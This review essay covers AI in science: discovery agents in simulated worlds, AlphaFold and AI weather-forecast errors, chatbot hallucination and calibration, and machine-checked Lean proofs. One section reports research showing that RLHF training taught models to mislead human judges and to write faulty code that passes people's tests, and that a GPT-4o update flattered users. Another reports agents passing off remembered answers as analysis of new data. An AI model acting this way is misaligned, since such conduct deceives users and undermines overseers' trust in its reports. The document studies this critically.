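In all of these tests, the agent knows from the start that there is a law to find. Nobody had told Le Verrier that when he discovered that Mercury's orbit was turning too fast. In October 2026, Yang, Wang and colleagues put 12 models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and told them only to explore (*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*). The models could also build tools, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform. In 14 of the 15 scenes, one physical law differed from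 the real one. A discovery counted only if the agent's report gave the right law and its experiments supported every claim.

Of the 12 models, only GPT-6-Astra made any discoveries, in 16.7% of its attempts. Its reports were nearly always well supported (97.6%) but gave the complete law only 19.0% of the time. Claude Opus 5 identified the right law in 16.7% of attempts, but none of its reports had adequate support. A reader who didn't know the answers would have had no good way to tell which of those reports were right.

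In one scene, a red ball started moving while the agent was holding a blue one. GPT-6-Astra dropped its planned collision test to investigate, and eventually found that pushing or throwing either ball pauses a hidden force on the red one. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its plan. In another scene, a red and a blue ball changed colour when they collided. They might have swapped colours, or each might have flipped to the other colour. To find out which, GPT-6-Astra collided two red balls. Flipping would have turned both blue, but they stayed red.

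When the researchers told GPT-6-Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue about the scene, its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. In the one scene with ordinary physics, 36.1% of all the models' reports claimed an altered law or gave an unsupported explanation, though none of GPT-6-Astra's did.

### What agents do with evidence

A correct law could still be a lucky guess, so some researchers examine how the agents reach their answers. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (April 2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues analysed more than 25,000 runs in eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. They tested three models that are now fairly old: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label each step in an agent's record as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief.

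| Pattern | Share of records |
|---|---|
| The agent obtained a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test of it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief after evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent tested one hypothesis with several independent kinds of evidence | 7% |

The 26% is a share of all records, not just those where evidence refuted a belief, and an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. Agents ignored results most often in routine procedures (82% of records), where a result may need no response. But even in tasks that depended on forming and testing hypotheses, they ignored results in 60% of records. On two of those tasks, an agent had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time in four to six attempts.

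The software around the model made little difference to performance. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that such software can't repair these failures, and that developers will have to train the models to reason better. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (July 2026) gives some reason to doubt that conclusion. Agents that only made a plan never stated a belief and then updated it. When the researchers required agents to record how strongly they believed each hypothesis, and to tie every change to a piece of evidence, the agents reversed some of their beliefs, in both directions and in every task. The protocol also gives people a record to check, although the written beliefs may not be what drives the agent's behaviour.

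A later paper, *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026), tests more directly whether agents use evidence. The researchers gave agents biological data, then changed the data to support a different answer. The agents often kept their original answer. Claude agents were right 95% of the time by the usual measure, but only 41% of the time when the researchers required their answers to rest on the data. Hiding the gene names made the agents respond more to reversed evidence, which suggests that they had been relying on what they already knew.

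Scientists can sometimes reasonably keep a well-supported belief when new data seem to contradict it. Euler advised astronomers to doubt their calculations before they doubted Newton, and he was right about Jupiter and Saturn. A biologist who saw data that contradicted a well-known fact might reasonably suspect a mislabelled sample, but she would mention the conflict. If an agent presents the remembered answer as its analysis of the new data, the user will think the data confirm that answer.

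### Models that have not read Einstein

Another way to separate discovery from memory is to train a language model only on old texts. It would be impressive if a model trained on nothing written after 1900 still arrived at relativity. Several models trained only on old texts now exist. *GPT-1905*, by the developer mhla, describes one with 3.29 billion weights, trained on books and newspapers from before 1905. Its training text covers Lorentz's theory of the electron and Planck's early work but not special relativity.

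So far these models are poor tests, whatever they answer. They are small because not much old text is available in digital form. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave several of them easy multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would get about 25%. A sister model of GPT-1905, with a cutoff of 1900, got 36.7%, while a modern model of similar size got 77.4%. If a model struggles with school science, its failure to find relativity is very weak evidence about larger models.

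Success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge leaks into the training text through modern notes, catalogue entries and scanning errors. One model whose training text was meant to end in 1930 correctly said who was US president in 1936. Another, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Luo and colleagues filtered their texts more strictly and trained a model with 7.24 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913, two years before Einstein explained Mercury's orbit. They say removing every leak remains difficult.

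### What an invented world leaves out

The anomalies in invented worlds are usually enormous. Suppose gravity weakened with the power 1.5 of the distance. By Newton's formula for the turning of an orbit, a planet on a nearly circular path would then travel

$$\frac{360^\circ}{\sqrt{3-1.5}} \approx 294^\circ$$

from one closest approach to the next, so its orbit would turn by 66 degrees each time. The unexplained part of Mercury's motion was a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, more than two million times smaller. An agent that quickly identifies a large change in a law might never notice a small one.

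Experiments are also much easier in a simulator. An agent can put a particle anywhere and repeat the measurement a minute later, whereas astronomers couldn't move Mercury and Eddington had to wait for an eclipse. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds contain few particles and no faulty instruments, only a little random noise. Nothing in them resembles the blurred plates from Sobral. The real data in Huang and colleagues' study are more like those plates, but the researchers can judge a new formula only by its fit and by the scientific requirements they thought to check.

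In an invented world, someone wrote the law, so the researchers can compare the agent's answer with the correct one, which is usually short. This comparison showed that GPT-5.5 sometimes predicted the motion well but got the physics wrong. Scientists who use the same model on a new problem will have no known law to compare against, so they will see only the good predictions and will have to look for errors in the physics themselves.

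The worlds also contain only laws that their designers could think of. Astronomers inventing such worlds in 1890 would not have included curved space and time, which were needed to explain Mercury's orbit. Passing every test would show that an agent can find laws people have already imagined, which would be very useful, but not that it can find laws nobody has imagined.

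## AI systems in use: which errors can be anticipated

People who use AI for real work usually can't look up the right answer, so they need some idea beforehand of when the AI is likely to be wrong. Rathkopf uses the term "corrosive hallucination" for an error that comes without this warning. It has to meet two conditions:

- It misleads people, so that they draw a wrong conclusion or make a bad decision. Deliberate simplifications, such as treating a planet as a single point, don't count.
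- It is hard to anticipate, because nobody has a method for finding out when it is more likely to happen.

Whether an output misleads depends on how people read it. Rathkopf gives the example of a website of computer-generated cat pictures. Anyone who takes the pictures for photographs of real animals is wrong, but they are a good guide to what cats look like.

Rathkopf argues that scientists can keep such errors under control in AlphaFold and the weather model GenCast. Chatbots are a harder case.

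### AlphaFold's confidence scores

AlphaFold gives a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, for each amino acid in a protein. It is an estimate of another score, the local distance difference test (lDDT), which biologists can calculate once they know the real structure. They take the distances from one amino acid to the others within 15 ångströms (Å) and see how many the prediction got right. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, and bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart. The score is

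$$\text{lDDT} = \frac{100}{4}\left(f_{0.5}+f_1+f_2+f_4\right)$$

where $f_t$ is the fraction of those distances that are wrong by less than $t$ Å. If the four fractions are 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, the score is 79.

AlphaFold has to estimate this score without the real structure. As Rathkopf explains, one part of the network learned to do so during training, from proteins whose structures experimenters had already determined. For a new protein, that part bases its estimate only on the network's internal numbers.

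One might object that a network that gets the structure wrong will probably get the score wrong too. Rathkopf replies that the score only has to track experimental results, which people can check. The documentation for Phenix, a program for determining structures from experimental data, gives this comparison:

| Confidence score | Median error | Share with an error above 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
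| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

AlphaFold's confidence score is a good guide to which parts of a prediction to doubt. But even among the positions with the highest scores, one in ten is off by more than the length of a chemical bond, which could ruin the design of a drug meant to fit there. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions directly with experimental data and recommend treating even those with very high confidence scores as hypotheses.

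Many proteins have disordered regions, stretches that never settle into one shape. AlphaFold 2 usually draws them as long, loose ribbons with low confidence scores, which a biologist is unlikely to mistake for a real structure. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, starts from random atom positions and refines them step by step. Its developers found that this method could produce plausible but false compact structures in disordered regions. They reduced the problem by training the new network partly on predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold, so that it learned to produce ribbons there too.

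Abramson and colleagues (2024), who introduced AlphaFold 3 in Nature, say that the invented structures that remain usually have very low confidence scores but may not look like ribbons. A biologist who looks only at the picture may therefore miss the warning in the scores.

The score can also be high for a structure that a protein adopts only under certain conditions. The European Bioinformatics Institute's training guide to AlphaFold gives the example of 4E-BP2, a human protein that is disordered on its own. AlphaFold 2 confidently predicts a helix that forms only when the protein binds to a partner. Biologists can explain this error because the bound structure was in the training data, but they could not have detected it from the score.

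### Weather forecasts and the next day's weather

Forecasters find out within days whether a forecast was right. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs AI models alongside its physics-based ones, and in 2025 this quick feedback helped its developers find a fault in the AI model AIFS Single. The model kept predicting rain at the same few points, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia, even under clear skies. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm.

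ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, a public list of the weather model's faults, traces false rain in the forecasts to an unphysical link between soil moisture and rainfall. The developers had given soil moisture too much importance in training. They cut its contribution by a factor of 100 and retrained the model, and the false rain disappeared.

People can therefore sometimes find and correct an error in a neural network without interpreting its weights. In this case, they traced the error to a training setting. But retraining also changed the rest of the model, whose skill afterwards was "equivalent (but not identical)".

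The developers could prevent some other errors altogether. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, report that an earlier version sometimes predicted negative rainfall. It could also predict more convective rain (the part that comes from rising warm air) than total rain. They added a final step that turns negative rainfall into zero and calculates convective rain as

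$$\text{convective rain} = h(x) \times \text{total rain}$$

where $x$ is the network's raw output and $h$ forces it to lie between 0 and 1. The forecast can no longer break either rule, whatever the weights are. It can still put the rain in the wrong country.

Forecasters also need to know how far to trust a particular forecast, so they run an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts. If 15 out of 50 forecasts predict rain, forecasters put the chance of rain at about 30%. The AI model GenCast creates its ensemble by starting each forecast from different random noise. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model was more accurate than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and forecast range.

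Forecasters check how accurately an ensemble estimates its own error by dividing the typical spread of its members by the typical error of their average. The ratio should be close to 1, and a lower value means the ensemble is overconfident. GenCast's ratio was usually close to 1.

ECMWF has since put its own AI ensemble into service. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, checked a year of its forecasts against weather stations and balloons as well as ECMWF's own estimates of the weather. The AI ensemble beat the physics-based one by up to 25% on some measures but was worse at predicting wind near the ground. When Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm of rain on parts of the Alps in 24 hours in April 2025, both ensembles predicted too little rain, the AI ensemble by more. Two weeks later, the AI ensemble came closer than the physics-based one to the temperatures of a French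 heatwave.

### Record-breaking weather

Neural networks learn from past weather, so they might be expected to do worst when the weather is unprecedented. To test this, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three AI models with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed physics-based forecast. They used events in 2020 that broke local records for the month, including 162,751 cases of record heat, as well as records for cold and wind.

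Most of the AI models predicted temperature better than HRES across all of that year's weather, but HRES was better on record-breaking events at almost every forecast range. The AI forecasts were too cool for record heat and too warm for record cold, and the error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The AI models also tended to fail on the same events.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that this comparison was unfair. The AI models in it each gave a single forecast, and their developers had trained them to minimise the squared error. The best forecast by that standard is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 38 °C, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 40 °C and a 70% chance of reaching 34 °C. The average is

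$$0.3\times40 + 0.7\times34 = 35.8\ ^\circ\text{C}$$

so the model never predicts a record, even if it has the odds exactly right. A single physics-based run represents one possible outcome, so it would predict 40 °C about 30% of the time.

Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, using temperatures over land in 2022. The two AI ensembles were WeatherGen, an operational version of GenCast, and Google's newer WeatherNext 2. The table also includes the physics-based ensemble after a standard statistical correction. The last column gives the Brier score for forecasts three days ahead. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, which is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not.

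| Ensemble | Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | Records that occurred per record forecast | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | about 0.97 | 24% |

Record heat occurred 48% more often than the physics-based ensemble implied. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every forecast in the ensemble from 36 and 12 hours earlier. Every equation in the ensemble has a physical meaning, but at short range its spread for temperatures near the ground was only about two thirds of its error.

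The averaging argument explains why the single AI forecasts predicted too few records, but not why their errors on record days were larger. In the example, the average is always 4.2 °C too low on days that reach 40 °C. A physics-based run that picked one of the two outcomes at random would be exactly right on 30% of those days and 6 °C too low on the rest, for a root-mean-square error of 5.0 °C. Averaging alone should therefore have given the AI models smaller errors than the physics-based model.

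HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast higher temperatures than the average of the physics-based ensemble for more than 80% of heat records, so it may contain extra information or simply tend to forecast higher temperatures. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compares single forecasts by their potential accuracy, which is roughly how good they would be after an ideal statistical correction. The AI models did better on records by this measure, which suggests that their errors were regular enough for users to correct.

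The results also depend on what counts as a record. Wessel and colleagues used two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022, which contain 795,818 and 622,799 cases of record heat but share only 317,268. The AI ensembles clearly did better than the physics-based ensemble on the first reconstruction, but results on the second were mixed. At 5,778 weather stations the AI ensembles did better again, though about half of the records were hotter than all their forecasts, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble. The study covers one year and one variable, and doesn't rule out that AI models have trouble with unprecedented weather.

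The errors that Zhang and colleagues found are no longer corrosive in Rathkopf's sense, because forecasters now know the direction of the errors and when they get larger. That knowledge came from comparing forecasts with nearly 250,000 cases of record heat, cold and wind.

### Can good scientific practice make the errors harmless?

Rathkopf's case for AlphaFold and GenCast relies on two safeguards. The first is theory. He says the developers of both systems penalised physically impossible outputs during training. The developers' accounts don't fit this claim well. Price and colleagues describe a standard training method for GenCast, in which the network learns to remove noise from weather data. Abramson and colleagues write that AlphaFold 3's new method let them drop the penalties for impossible chemical geometry.

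Theory does enter through the training data. GenCast learned from a reconstruction of past weather that scientists made by combining observations with a physics-based model. Training on such data makes plausible forecasts more likely but does not guarantee them, and AIFS has predicted negative rainfall.

The second safeguard is screening, in which scientists use confidence scores or the spread of an ensemble to decide which outputs to trust. The evidence for screening is much better than for the first safeguard, but the spread reveals only errors that differ between forecasts. In London in July 2022, the physics-based forecasts all predicted temperatures that were too low. The forecasts in an AI ensemble can also share an error.

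Screening works for these systems mainly because people keep measuring the outcomes. Biologists determine more structures every year and weather stations report every day, so users can find out whether predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. For many questions that people ask chatbots, no one ever measures the outcome.

### How often chatbots are wrong

Researchers can still ask chatbots questions with known answers and count the errors. Several sets of results from 2025 show how widely the rates vary:

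- OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* covers typical ChatGPT requests, with web search available.
- OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* covers SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, without web search.
- *AA-Omniscience*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, contains 6,000 difficult questions from specialist fields.
- Linardon and colleagues, in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication in Mental Health Research*, had a model write six literature reviews and looked up every reference.
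- Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, cites a study by Volk and colleagues of references on scientific topics with a broad consensus.

| What the researchers counted | Model | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a major factual error, typical requests | GPT-4o | August 2025 | 20.6% |
| The same | GPT-5, thinking version | August 2025 | 4.8% |
| Wrong answers, SimpleQA | o4-mini | September 2025 | 75% |
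| The same | GPT-5 mini, thinking version | September 2025 | 26% |
| Wrong answers, AA-Omniscience | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | about 41% |
| Invented references, mental health | GPT-4o | November 2025 | 19.9% |
| Invented references, consensus topics | ChatGPT | 2025 | 0.6% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the exact figures are out of date. The range from 0.6% to 75% still shows that chatbots have no single error rate. SimpleQA is so hard partly because its makers chose questions that an earlier model had got wrong.

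Users can partly anticipate invented references from the topic. In Linardon's test, GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28% and 29% on two less studied disorders. But users are less likely to spot an invented reference on an obscure topic. Checking that a reference exists is not enough, since 45% of the real ones contained mistakes, such as a wrong date or identifier.

### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

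A chatbot that was often wrong would be much less dangerous if its confidence were low when it was likely to be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the probabilities the model assigned to the options in multiple-choice questions with how often those options were correct. Before OpenAI trained the model on human feedback, the two differed by 0.7 percentage points on average. Afterwards, they differed by 7.4 points.

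Most users never see these probabilities and can only ask the chatbot how sure it is. Wei and colleagues (2024) asked several OpenAI models this in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the paper that introduced SimpleQA. All the models overstated their confidence, although larger models did so less. Answers with higher stated confidence were more often right, so stated confidence can help a user rank a chatbot's answers, but the percentage itself may be far too high.

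AlphaFold's scores also come from the network that made the prediction. They are more useful because biologists have compared them with many experiments, on the same kind of problem people use them for. Stated confidence that matches accuracy on trivia questions may not match it on legal ones.

### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace false answers to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns from a huge amount of text. It can learn spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern. The researchers argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong when it answers, even if the text contains no mistakes.

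This doesn't make false answers inevitable, because a model could say "I don't know". According to the second part of the argument, models often don't because most of the popular tests that developers use to compare them give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p$ points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who want high scores therefore produce models that guess, like students in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

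The SimpleQA results illustrate this. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and the small GPT-5 model 22%, so o4-mini ranks higher by correct answers. But it declined to answer only 1% of the questions, while the GPT-5 model declined 52% and gave about a third as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. A guess then earns on average

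$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t$ at 75%, for example, a wrong answer costs 3 points. This would remove the reward for guessing, but a model could still be confidently wrong. It also requires graders who know the right answers.

### Errors shaped by human approval

Developers also train chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. Those people can reward an answer only for seeming right to them, so the training may leave in place, or even encourage, the kinds of error they don't notice. An astronomer's blind spots, by contrast, have no effect on how Mars moves.

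Training can make a chatbot more accurate and still reduce the share of its errors that judges notice. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 answers are false and that the judges notice 80 of them. Training then removes 90% of the errors they notice and none of the others, which leaves 8 errors that they notice and 20 that they don't. The error rate has fallen from 10% to 2.8%, but the judges now notice only 29% of the errors instead of 80%.

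Wen and colleagues (2024) found a stronger effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training). They gave people a few minutes to judge answers to questions about a long text. After the training, the model was no better at the task, but people accepted its wrong answers 24 percentage points more often. On programming problems, the increase was 18 points. Some of the faulty programs passed the tests that people wrote for them and were harder to read than those the model wrote before the training. The models were small and the judges had little time, so the effect could be weaker with experts who have more.

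In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the widely used chatbot flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company said that it had begun using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and that this had probably weakened the signals that limited flattery.

A defender of AI can reply that human theorists also want approval, from journal referees, employers and colleagues. In a 1974 speech, the physicist Richard Feynman described what happened after Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron and got a value slightly too low. Later results rose gradually instead of going straight to the right value. Feynman explained that physicists looked harder for mistakes when their results were far from Millikan's.

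This is good evidence that scientists are not immune to the problem. But physicists' hopes did not affect the electron's charge, and further measurements eventually gave the right value. A chatbot's user has a similar safeguard only if somebody can check the answer against something other than people's opinion of it.

The argument also doesn't apply to all AI. GenCast was trained on weather data and AlphaFold on measured protein structures, so their training didn't depend on human approval of their answers. Developers can also train language models on mathematics and code that a program can check. The worry is greatest for questions where human approval was the only training signal and is still the only check on the answers.

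### Estimating uncertainty from the weights

Statisticians are also trying to work out a network's uncertainty from its weights. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, published a method for this in October. Training gives one set of weights, but other sets might fit the data almost as well and give different answers. Nobody can explore every combination of a million weights, so the method looks at a few:

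1. Find the directions in which changing the weights together does most to worsen the network's fit to its data.
2. Make many random changes to the weights along these directions. In direction $j$, the variance of the changes is

$$\sigma_j^2 = \frac{1}{\beta\lambda_j + 1/\sigma_0^2}$$

3. Run the network with each altered set of weights and use the spread of its answers as the uncertainty.
4. Add more directions until the 90% ranges contain at least 90% of the measurements in a set kept out of training.

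Here $\lambda_j$ measures how sharply the fit gets worse, $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance assumed before seeing any data, and $\beta$ sets how much weight the data get. In standard statistics, $\beta$ grows with the amount of data. Edeling and Coveney found that this made the ranges too narrow, so they kept $\beta$ fixed.

Edeling and Coveney tested the method on a network with about a million weights that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. Three directions were enough, whereas with the standard $\beta$ even 50 directions gave 90% ranges that contained only about 60% of the measurements. But they used the same hundred or so measurements to choose the number of directions and to judge the ranges, so this was not an independent test.

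They acknowledge that the method describes uncertainty only around one trained set of weights, and that a quite different set might fit just as well. They also tried it on a network that generates molecules, but only to see how sensitive its output was. With three directions, the number of chemically valid molecules fell from 8,692 to 4,435 out of 10,000. They leave language models adapted to particular tasks for future work. In *How Science Works*, Highfield (2026), who has written with Coveney, adds that nobody has yet shown that the method can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

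Highfield compares this with an earlier study of CovidSim, a simulation that influenced Britain's first lockdown in 2020. Coveney's team found that three of its 940 parameters accounted for half to two thirds of the variation in predicted deaths. One was the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, which epidemiologists can measure. In the concrete network, 1,000 of the million weights accounted for about 95% of the sensitivity, but nobody can measure what a weight should be.

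CovidSim also shows that a model with meaningful parameters can reach its users without error bars that reflect its uncertainty. In one scenario, the average death toll over thousands of runs was almost double the toll from the single run in the report the government had received.

### Errors that nobody noticed

The table compares the three kinds of system by the four questions about detecting, locating, correcting and estimating errors.

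| Question | AlphaFold | AI weather forecasts | Chatbot answers the user can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people detect an error? | Yes, by determining the structure | Yes, usually within days | Only if someone else can check |
| Can they locate it? | To a region of the protein | Sometimes, to a training setting | Sometimes to a false statement, seldom to its cause |
| Can they correct it and keep the rest? | Yes, by replacing that region with measured data | Often, though retraining slightly changes other forecasts | They can correct one answer, but retraining may change others |
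| Can they estimate it beforehand? | Yes, with scores tested against experiments | Yes, with probabilities tested against the weather | Roughly, from tests on similar questions |

All of this evidence comes from errors that somebody found. The judge who received six invented court decisions discovered them because lawyers and judges look cases up. If a chatbot gives slightly wrong diet advice, the user may never find out. Few reported errors can mean that a system is accurate or that its errors are hard to see.

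Researchers can sometimes estimate how many errors they have missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors in a set of answers and another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors on the first one's list, so presumably found about half of all the errors, which makes the total about 60. Together they found 50, so about 10 remain. But this works only if the reviewers miss different things. If some errors look right to everybody, both reviewers will miss them and the estimate will be too low. Using AI models as reviewers may not help, since models with similar training can share blind spots, as the weather models did.

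Checking a random sample of outputs is safer than checking only those that people have complained about. If 300 random checks turn up no errors, researchers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To show that it is below one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 error-free checks.

Average accuracy also says little about the worst case. *Hallucinations of AI Science Models* describes experiments in which a network matched a simple mathematical curve well overall but was completely wrong at a few points. For a broad class of problems, the number of examples needed to guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ everywhere grows at least as fast as

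$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^d$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving the permitted error multiplies that minimum by 1,024. Developers can do better if they know something about the problem, for example that the answer changes smoothly.

Random checks also require someone who can establish the right answer. Nobody can do that for a prediction of how much a drug will help one patient, so a long record without a known error would not be evidence that such predictions are accurate.

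## Machine-checked proofs: certainty without understanding

Testing a random sample of an AI system's answers can show how often the system is wrong, but it leaves some doubt about every answer outside the sample. People can do better in mathematics, because a computer can check every step of a proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it. In 2026 AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of several famous results. Some of these proofs are so long that nobody has read them in full.

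### How a proof checker works

In a formal proof, every step follows from the foundations of mathematics by the basic rules of logic. As Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains, a person could in theory check such a proof by hand, but it has far too many steps. Mathematicians therefore use programs called proof assistants. The most popular is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. Here is a complete Lean proof:

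```
theorem detach (P Q : Prop) (h₁ : P → Q) (h₂ : P) : Q := h₁ h₂
```

`P` and `Q` stand for any two statements. The theorem is that if P implies Q (assumption `h₁`) and P is true (assumption `h₂`), then Q is true. Everything before `:=` is the statement of the theorem, and `h₁ h₂` is the proof. Lean treats a proof of "P implies Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, so `h₁ h₂` means "apply `h₁` to `h₂`". Lean confirms that `h₁` accepts proofs of P, that `h₂` is one, and that the result is a proof of Q. If the proof were written `h₂ h₁` instead, Lean would report an error there, because `h₂` is not a function.

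Long proofs contain a huge number of small steps like this, and helper programs or AI systems usually fill them in. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks the finished proof. If the kernel works correctly, it rejects any invalid proof, whatever mistakes the helpers or AI systems made, so nobody has to trust the author.

The kernel can have faults too. In August 2026 de Moura published an account of a "soundness bug", a kind of fault that could let the kernel accept a proof of something false. But programmers can repair the kernel and recheck every old proof, and they have also written independent checkers.

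Machine checking matters most for long proofs. Suppose each page of a 1,000-page proof has one chance in 1,000 of containing an error that careful readers miss. If the pages are independent, the chance that the whole proof is sound is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its AI, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematician's blog about Lean, reports that OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error.

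### What people still have to judge

Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement says what they meant. Xena's example is an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which in ordinary notation reads

$$\text{for all } a,b,c,n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n+b^n \ne c^n$$

Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Fermat's theorem is about positive whole numbers.

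People would soon notice this slip, because nobody could prove the statement. A slip that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If somebody required positive numbers but typed $n=3$ instead of $n\ge3$, Lean would accept a proof that covered only cubes, a case mathematicians settled centuries ago.

The division of labour still saves people a great deal of work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem's statement fits on one line, but the proof has 13 million lines, and Xena reports that checking it took a machine with 96 processor cores.

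Other statements are much harder to judge. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof that a known list of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, is complete. To be sure what this theorem states, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports no encounter with anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. If a definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would probably have been false and impossible to prove. But the proof offers no such check against a definition that wrongly lets extra groups onto the list, which could make the theorem easier to prove.

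People can also assume that Lean code proves more than it does. According to Xena, OpenAI's October release included Lean code for 290 theorems, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more.

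### The Yang–Mills proof

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a kind of theory that turned out to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Its central quantity is the field strength

$$F_{\mu\nu} = \partial_\mu A_\nu - \partial_\nu A_\mu + [A_\mu, A_\nu]$$

Here $A$ is the field, $\mu$ and $\nu$ label directions in space and time, $\partial$ measures how fast the field changes in a direction, and the bracket means $A_\mu A_\nu - A_\nu A_\mu$. In electromagnetism the $A$'s are ordinary numbers, so the bracket is zero. For the strong nuclear force they are matrices and the bracket usually isn't zero, so the particles that carry the force, called gluons, act on one another. "Pure" Yang–Mills theory contains gluons but no quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons.

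To make a quantum prediction, physicists in effect average over every possible arrangement of the field. They usually approximate this, for example by replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a physicist's blog post, explains that these methods are well tested, but that nobody had proved there was an exact theory behind them that satisfied a consistent set of axioms. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving a problem with two halves. The first is to prove that such a theory exists in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). The second, still open in late November 2026, is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

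On 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the company's AI had proved existence, as part of a larger set of results about the strong force. OpenAI called the manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. David Gross, who won a Nobel Prize for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory, assembled a committee with Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe had written the prize problem's official description, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, with Edward Witten.

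The committee didn't need to check the formal proof line by line. Its members write that a computer settles whether the proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether OpenAI's AI had proved the theorem the company announced (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, statement dated 25 November). In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues described how they compared the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the written one. The written version runs to 1,147 pages, according to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*.

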